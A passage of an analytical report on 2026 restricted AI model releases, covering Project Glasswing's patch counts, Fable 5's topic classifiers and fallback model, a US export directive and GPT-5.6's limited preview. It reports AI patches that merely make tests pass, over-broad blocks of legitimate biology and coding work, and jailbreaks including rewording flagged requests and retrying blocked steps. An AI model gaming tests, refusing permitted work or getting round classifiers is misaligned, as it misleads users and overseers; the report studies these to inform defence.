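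The restriction is easier to justify because defenders who were left out could still search their code with public models, as Carlini and colleagues urged. They could not get a model that reliably builds exploits, but attackers need that more than defenders do. The restriction still hurt these defenders, because a working exploit is the best proof that a suspected flaw is worth someone's time.

### What the partners found

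By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

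The US government also tested the model on its own systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites an official who said the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems.

Outsiders can check very little of this, because partners report to Anthropic, which publishes totals, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about flaws in their own products. Mozilla's 271 repairs are the clearest case of a partner using early access as Anthropic intended. The progress report gives no number of repairs for most of the ten thousand flaws.

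### A public count of open-source repairs

Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is better documented. Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger, which hides the details until the software's maintainers have had time to fix the problems. For each hidden finding, the ledger shows a hash, a code computed from the finding's description, so that Anthropic cannot quietly change the description later.

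The security company VulnCheck has examined the ledger several times. In November, its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. The other 2,266 entries were duplicates, withdrawn findings and flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone.

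Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws patched by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), nearly three times the ledger's figure. The table combines the dashboard's November figures with its first totals, which Openwall (2026) reproduced in May, and with the September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
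| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

The number of new fixes depends heavily on which row is used. VulnCheck stressed that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in two months. The dashboard gained 208 over the same period. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and explained that the dashboard includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. VulnCheck's tracking also suggests that 217 is too low, since it found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of flaws.

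More than half of the 4,866 reports were also recent, since the ledger listed only 2,096 such flaws in early September. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and that period had probably not ended for most of the newer reports.

Even the higher count is low. According to the dashboard, maintainers patched 532 flaws between 22 May and 2 November, slightly more than three a day, and the pace barely changed while the number of reports more than tripled. At that rate, clearing the 4,458 reports without a patch would take nearly four years. Some of those reports are mistaken and will never need a patch, but that is still far longer than Anthropic expected to have, which was a year at most.

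### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger covers only open-source software. As Cornelißen notes, it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. Mozilla's 271 repairs also cannot be reconciled with the ledger, which lists 217 fixes across at least 113 projects. Project Glasswing mainly targeted the partners' own products, so judging it by the ledger alone leaves out most of the work.

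Other omissions make the record look better than it is. Users may not have installed the patches that maintainers released. The totals also include findings from other Claude models, some from before Mythos Preview was announced, so they cannot be used to measure what early access to Mythos Preview added.

Some of the flaws would have been fixed anyway. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes a case in which the security start-up AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

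VulnCheck also argued that the danger was overstated because attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it tracked. Like the lack of misuse of GPT-2, this is hard to interpret, because the flaws could have been useless to attackers or defenders could have fixed them first. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen points out, so both sides have a stake in this dispute.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

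A model can search a thousand projects at once, but people then have to check and report each finding. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were real flaws that nobody had found time to report.

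Maintainers are often volunteers, and they were already flooded with poor reports written with AI. In May they took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can patch their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

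In October, Anthropic tried to work around the shortage of reviewers by offering open-source projects free scans, with maintainers able to choose to sort through the results themselves (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Poireault reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked for all of them.

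This helps projects with spare staff, but in others it moves the bottleneck to the people with the least time. Curl received 45 reports and had published 34 of them by early November. Of those 34, its maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and they were still assessing nine.

The disagreement over severity has grown as more people have reviewed the findings. In April, outside reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's rating for 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they confirmed that rating for 62%. In September, among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The samples differ, so this is not a clean trend, but maintainers know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Inflated ratings waste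 their time by making it harder to choose what to fix first.

Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real is compatible with curl's experience. The rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, and it covers only the findings that the outside firms checked (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

The obvious remedy is to have AI write the patches too, as many Glasswing partners do. But in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complicated, serious flaws and got few complete repairs. The models often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw but left others open, or added a check that made the tests pass without fixing the cause. Six hard cases cannot show how often AI patches fail on ordinary flaws, but they suggest that an experienced programmer still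 has to read the patch, which takes human time.

Checking findings more carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own group runs a much smaller AI search, verifies every finding and sends proof with each report. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Anthropic's spending favoured searching, with up to $100 million in credits compared with $4 million in donations to groups that support maintainers. Partners could also use the credits to write patches, but a volunteer with 45 reports to read needs paid help more than another scan.

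### Who got in first

Project Glasswing began with some of the richest companies in the world, which already had large security teams. Several of them sell security products, so early access also gave them a commercial advantage. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the world cannot keep relying on a single private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure.

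The best defence of Anthropic's choice is that these companies' software is so widely used. A small hospital gains more from a safer Windows or Linux than it would from a hacking model that none of its staff could use. The argument is weaker for an organisation that runs its own unusual software, because no partner will repair it. Commey's model of excluded defenders, who may wait longer for a substitute than attackers do, fits such an organisation well.

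Anthropic conceded part of the point. In June, when about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input once the credits ran out, but its successor costs $8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

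Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of members of a private online forum had gained access to the model without permission on the day of the announcement. They had used it regularly since then, but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company saw no sign of the activity spreading further.

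The incident was embarrassing for a company that had just called the model too dangerous to release. It was less damaging than the Stable Diffusion leak, because the intruders did not obtain the weights and Anthropic could still cut off their access. But they apparently needed only one weak supplier to get in. The 150 organisations Anthropic added in June had to meet security requirements, but every new partner still brings more staff and suppliers who might let someone in.

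### Was it publicity?

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, complained that almost nothing had been patched, and objected to Anthropic asking for trust while withholding the details.

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and OpenAI was also suspected of seeking publicity when it announced GPT-2. Schneier's doubt about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws has fair support in Epoch's review. But Anthropic's stronger reason for the restriction was the model's ability to exploit flaws, and independent evidence supports that claim. A restriction can serve both publicity and caution. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for about two months and promised credits, though it gained large customers who were learning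 to depend on the model.

His complaint about secrecy has weakened. The hashes in the ledger commit Anthropic to particular descriptions, and by November it had published dozens of flaws by name, including one that would have let attackers forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. But most of the findings remain hidden, and a hash cannot show that a hidden flaw is real.

### Did open-weight models make the restriction pointless?

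Two months after the announcement, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that free models had already made attackers dangerous enough. One evaluation had found the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured security tasks with leading American models released a month or two earlier.

Uren's main example is a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave them vague instructions and said the companies had authorised his work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Rewording the requests was enough to get past these flags. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine.

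This is good evidence that ordinary break-ins do not require Mythos Preview, but it does little to show that withholding the model achieved nothing. The same evaluation found Kimi weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws, the abilities that Anthropic was trying to keep scarce. Attackers who can already carry out ordinary break-ins would still be more dangerous if they also had Mythos Preview.

The newsletter Interconnects, which strongly supports open-weight models, expected them to take 6 to 18 months to match a closed laboratory's abilities. It roughly estimated that a model of this size would need about 100 specialised chips and $10,000 a day, which plenty of criminal groups and governments could afford but most amateurs could not. The newsletter pointed out that a strong open-weight model would also help the defenders whom Anthropic's Project Glasswing left out.

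Uren wants governments to stop trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals and to work on securing public and private systems instead. He expects everyone to eventually have a model like this on a desktop computer. If he is right, the restriction could not have lasted, and defenders should not have counted on it to last. But securing those systems is slow, as the maintainers' three patches a day show, and a delay of even a few months lets defenders get more of it done before the attacks begin.

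## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026: limits by topic and by customer

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model that was at least as powerful. Unusually, a weaker model answered when users asked about certain dangerous subjects. The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models by customer instead, admitting only about 20 whom the government had approved.

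### How Fable 5 decides which model answers

Anthropic surrounded Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. In Anthropic's own apps, the process works like this:

1. The user sends a request to Fable 5.
2. The classifiers check whether it concerns a blocked subject or tries to trick the safeguards.
3. If they find nothing, Fable 5 answers. Otherwise they stop it, and a fallback model answers. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.
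4. A notice tells the user which model answered.

Companies that use Fable 5 through the API can choose between a refusal and a handover to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic considers an answer from Opus 4.8 far better for the user than a refusal, which is surely true for a student asking about cell division.

The cybersecurity block covers building exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Another block covers distillation, in which a competitor collects a large number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. The competitor could then release a similar model without the safeguards.

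The block on biology and chemistry was the broadest. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It no longer trusted a narrow block, partly because of a test that used unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic's models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

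Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5's limits, like the filters on DALL·E 2, would therefore not constrain anyone who stole the weights. Members of Project Glasswing, the early-access scheme for defenders, got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity block. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity block but not the biology block.

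### A limit that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a limit on helping people build advanced AI, and this one was hidden from users. If someone asked for help with the system for training a large model, for example, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse. Anthropic could do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or making small changes to its weights, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

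Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Those developers were also its competitors, so the limit looked self-serving. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the hidden weakening "shockingly hostile". Within two days, Anthropic replaced it with the visible handover to an Opus model that it used for the other subjects.

The critics were right to object to the secrecy, whether or not the limit itself was justified. A researcher who gets a deliberately bad answer may blame the model, or may rely on the answer and waste weeks. Secrecy also hurts the developer, because users can't report a mistaken block if they don't know it happened.

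### What the tests found

Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the classifiers. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks rather than one answer. Participants in a public competition with rewards found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

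Britain's AI Security Institute came closer, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, so an attacker with more time might get further. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks, and aims instead to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they succeed. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

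In early data, the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or software exploits. If 2% of sessions came from biologists and the classifiers interrupted all of those sessions, that would add only two percentage points to the average.

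### The cost to legitimate researchers

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as it acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Even after relaxing the block in August, the company wrote that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Biologists also had the most to gain from Mythos 5. In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the model had made parts of its drug design work about ten times faster, and that its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Nearly all biologists outside the company had to keep using an Opus model.

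Biology questions are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every question about such toxins would have blocked that work too.

The problem was milder for programmers. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected mistaken handovers to become rarer (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

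Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that more precise classifiers would have taken weeks or months to build, and that without the block it would have had to withhold the whole model from everyone until they were ready. This is a good argument for launching with the block, but not for keeping it longer than necessary.

### How much a blocked user can still get

On a blocked subject, a user can still get whatever the fallback model can do, plus whatever the classifiers miss. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on tests where the classifiers intervened. This was a large reduction in its ability to build exploits, since Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at that task. But Opus 4.8 could still help an attacker, as the hacker in Uren's example had managed with GPT-5.2 and the older Opus 4.5.

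How much the classifiers miss depends on how often an attacker can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes five requests, each with a 10% chance of getting past the classifiers. An attacker who had to start over after every block would need 100,000 runs on average, while one who could reword and retry only the blocked request would need about 50 requests. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker could restart or go back a step over 400 turns. It had less success against Fable 5 than against earlier public models, and Anthropic had not yet seen anyone succeed on complex, realistic tasks.

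The patient attacker in this example would have about 45 requests blocked, which a company that keeps records could easily notice. The classifiers therefore protect much better when the company also monitors accounts. Monitoring works less well against someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts or first finds the right wording with a different model.

The limit on ability also rises whenever Anthropic upgrades the fallback model. According to the system card, blocked requests in the apps would go to "the most recent" Opus model. Opus 5 came out that summer, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* described it as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. By August, blocked biology requests went to Opus 5. The change therefore gave biologists better answers and would do the same for anyone with bad intentions, though Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable in biology than Fable 5.

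Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in November, although the company already sold Opus 5.5. Anthropic's own test results suggest a good reason for keeping the older model in this role.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 (September) | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step hacking scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
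| Finding known vulnerabilities again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

By November, Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line of models, had overtaken Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from two months earlier, on all three tests. If Anthropic had used Opus 5.5 without safeguards as the fallback, a blocked user would have received more help with hacking than a vetted user of Mythos 5.1. A developer that relies on a fallback must therefore keep an old model running or put safeguards on the newer one as well, and Anthropic now does both.

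### How the rules changed in five months

Anthropic changed the rules several times between June and November, mostly to loosen them.

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad blocks on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| 11 June | A visible handover replaces the hidden weakening of answers about building AI |
| 1 July | A new classifier closes one way round the cybersecurity block, but interrupts more ordinary coding |
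| 7 August | Biology handovers fall by about 85%, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stay blocked |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 keeps both blocks, and more professionals can apply for exemptions |

For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology questions are dangerous, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. People could then get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same 85% reduction as part of the Fable 5.1 launch. Axios was probably describing the August change, because Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes the biology safeguards as the same ones.

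Fable 5.1 also reduced interruptions over cybersecurity by roughly 60% for some users. Better classifiers account for only part of this reduction. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company as saying that another part came from letting the model look for vulnerabilities, though not build exploits for them. This limit is sensible because attackers need exploits more than defenders do.

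The September system card says Fable 5.1 has a wider "safety margin" and produces fewer false positives, two claims that seem to conflict. The safety margin consists of requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In June, Anthropic counted such blocks as false positives, but the September card counts only blocked uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under that definition, a company can widen its margin, deliberately interrupt more harmless work, and still report fewer errors, so interruptions per session are a better measure for users.

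Anthropic also had commercial reasons to loosen the rules. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. A developer under this pressure will tend to fix mistaken blocks faster than missed attacks, because customers complain about the blocks but attackers do not report their successes.

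By November, professionals had several ways to get more capability than the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Business customers could also use Claude Security, which scans their code with a Mythos model and suggests patches. They get the strong model's help with this one defensive task, but no direct access to it.

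### The order and the directive

The US government had been considering how to respond to Mythos Preview since the model appeared in April. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug makers must. People close to Silicon Valley opposed new controls.

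President Trump's executive order of 2 June was much milder than Hassett's proposal. It set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. O'Brien reported that the order described developers' participation as voluntary and that the framework was still unfinished in late June.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. *Fable's Return and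 Fallout* called the directive the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The public therefore knows the government's specific reasons mainly from Anthropic, the company the directive restricted. Anthropic traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud computing backer. They had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities despite the block. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

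Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given users only what they could already get elsewhere.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, came to a similar conclusion after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, which he called self-defeating in a race with China. Stamos had not surveyed the industry, but O'Brien reported that a broad group of experts had criticised the directive.

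The critics had much the stronger case on this finding, though the government could fairly worry that a method which unlocks a harmless task might also unlock a harmful one. Anthropic replied that its wide safety margin exists for this situation. A weak jailbreak gets a user answers to requests that are blocked only as a precaution, and getting further takes a much stronger one. Nobody had shown such a jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. Before cutting off every foreign user, the government could have had testers check whether the margin would hold.

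The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion, because much weaker models could do the same things.

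Politics may also have played a part. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington about Mythos, though he conceded "there was some truth to it". Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect passing the government's review depended at least as much on good relations as on safety standards.

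### GPT-5.6 for 20 customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and limited it by both topic and customer. It came in three sizes: Sol, the most capable, then Terra and Luna. The models had safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. If a classifier found something suspicious while Sol was writing an answer, the system could pause and have a larger model review the conversation. The approved customers could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

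OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives uncertainty about the model as the first of two reasons for the phased release. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete attack on its own, which kept it below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI added that no test can cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

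The second reason is that the government asked for it. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities, and at their request it began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. Accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. OpenAI calls it a request, while Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration barred the public release. OpenAI probably didn't need much persuading, since it had just seen a competitor lose its best product in an evening.

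OpenAI objected to making this kind of approval "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the defenders who need them. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a wide release, and hoped to work out a repeatable process with the government under the June order.

Only the listed customers could use two other models, which were less worrying than Sol. OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price. Restricting Terra probably kept little dangerous capability from the public, but it denied ordinary customers a cheaper product.

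### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, the day OpenAI announced the preview, the government began to lift its restrictions by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that two weeks of talks had produced "significant progress". On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

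In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that stopped Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. In a public statement quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Lutnick described the result as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a strong word here because the government's review framework was voluntary.

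The new classifier interrupted routine coding and debugging more often, and users complained within days. In September, Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, much the same activity that had led to the directive less than twelve weeks earlier. Users had lost the model for almost three weeks and then put up with a stricter classifier for two months, largely because of an activity Anthropic later considered safe for the general public.

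Anthropic still believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that improvised decisions can also leave the government less informed. If reporting a dangerous ability may lead to a sudden ban, the next company to discover one has a reason not to report it, and officials could lose the time they need to prepare.

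### Comparing the two kinds of limit

Limiting a model by topic mostly affects a few professions. With Fable 5, most people got nearly the full model, while biologists and security researchers got a weaker one for much of their work. A limit by customer restricts everyone who is not on the list, including people who only want to write a letter. It is hard to see how restricting them makes anyone safer, unless the developer doubts that its classifiers can distinguish harmless requests from attacks.

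That doubt is the best reason for limiting customers. If the classifiers fail, anyone who finds a jailbreak can use a public model's full abilities, whereas a model with 20 known users exposes them only to companies that could lose their contracts. A short preview therefore makes sense while testers are still looking for serious jailbreaks. The directive of 12 June also limited customers, but by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone intends harm and which Anthropic could not check quickly.

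Developers also learn different things from the two limits. OpenAI wanted its preview to show whether the safeguards got in the way of normal work. 20 companies can give useful answers to that, but they can't show what hostile strangers would try. OpenAI partly made up for this with outside experts, who were to keep attacking the models during the preview, and with automated attacks, which had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a standard AI chip. Anthropic's limit exposed Fable 5 to strangers directly and gave the company far more complaints to learn from. Anyone could test Fable 5 and send Anthropic a suspected jailbreak, whereas researchers could do this during the GPT-5.6 preview only if they were working with OpenAI or were on its list of approved customers.

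Limits by topic are easier to change in small steps than limits by customer, because a customer either has access or doesn't. Anthropic could allow questions about symptoms while still blocking virology, or tighten one rule in July and relax another in August. Adding customers is simple, but removing them disrupts whatever they have built on the model, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. When a government approves the customer list, the developer also needs the government's agreement to add to it.

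The verification programmes combine limits by topic with limits by customer. Everyone gets the model, the dangerous subjects stay blocked, and people who can show a professional need get an exemption for their own field. This restricts the public much less than a closed preview does, and restricts specialists less than a block without exceptions. The programmes work only if a small laboratory or a volunteer programmer can get through the application as easily as a large company.

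The block on biology will probably have to last longest. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that software companies may have needed only a few weeks' head start to repair their products before attackers had a similar model. Vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases take far longer to prepare, and no patch protects everybody at once. Anthropic could let the public search for software flaws after less than three months, but it has no comparable reason to expect that unrestricted help with virology will soon be safe.

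## How long a withheld capability stays scarce

However long a developer withholds a capability, it stays scarce only until someone else supplies it. For GPT-2 in 2019, that took about four to seven months. In 2026 the most likely supplier is a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights. Several groups measure how far such models trail closed ones, and most of their recent estimates fall between two and seven months.

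### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between the frontier and a fixed capability, either of which a policy on dangerous AI might target. The frontier is the best models at any given moment, which only a few companies can train because the cost rises every year. A fixed capability is a specific ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. However expensive it is at first, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

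Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Toner therefore opposes trying to permanently prevent dangerous AI abilities from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing so by tracking chips, locking down weights and adding safeguards.

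Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a capability spreads. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She gives two ways to lengthen it. One is limited delay, in which developers keep the newest models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. The other is better forecasting, for example through early tests of whether a model helps novices make biological weapons.

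Forecasting a capability does not keep it scarce for longer, but defenders can start preparing before anyone has demonstrated it. If testers foresee a capability six months before it appears, and it then takes six months to spread, defenders have a year to prepare. If a rival releases an equally good model, a restriction loses most of its value, but a forecast remains useful.

Toner thinks this may not be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat might leave too little time if critical infrastructure operators find it very hard to change their security practices. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Some people have told her that defenders can always use a newer model against attackers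 with an older one. She thinks this will work in some cases, but only as one part of the preparation.

A margin can shrink in at least four ways:

- Rivals catch up and release an equally capable model.
- Running costs fall, so more people can afford the capability and use it more often.
- New tools strengthen models that people have already downloaded.
- The limited version itself becomes good enough to do the harm.

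The usual statistics on open-weight models measure only the first of these.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The best-documented comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, on 70 short tasks. These included finding and exploiting flaws, working out how a program functions without its source code, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight called for ten years' experience or more. Each model had five attempts at each task.

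GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this network was therefore more than seven months.

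AISI's overall figure of four to seven months is the lag for the best open-weight model it tested, which is the right measure here because an attacker needs only one good model. The institute had earlier found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

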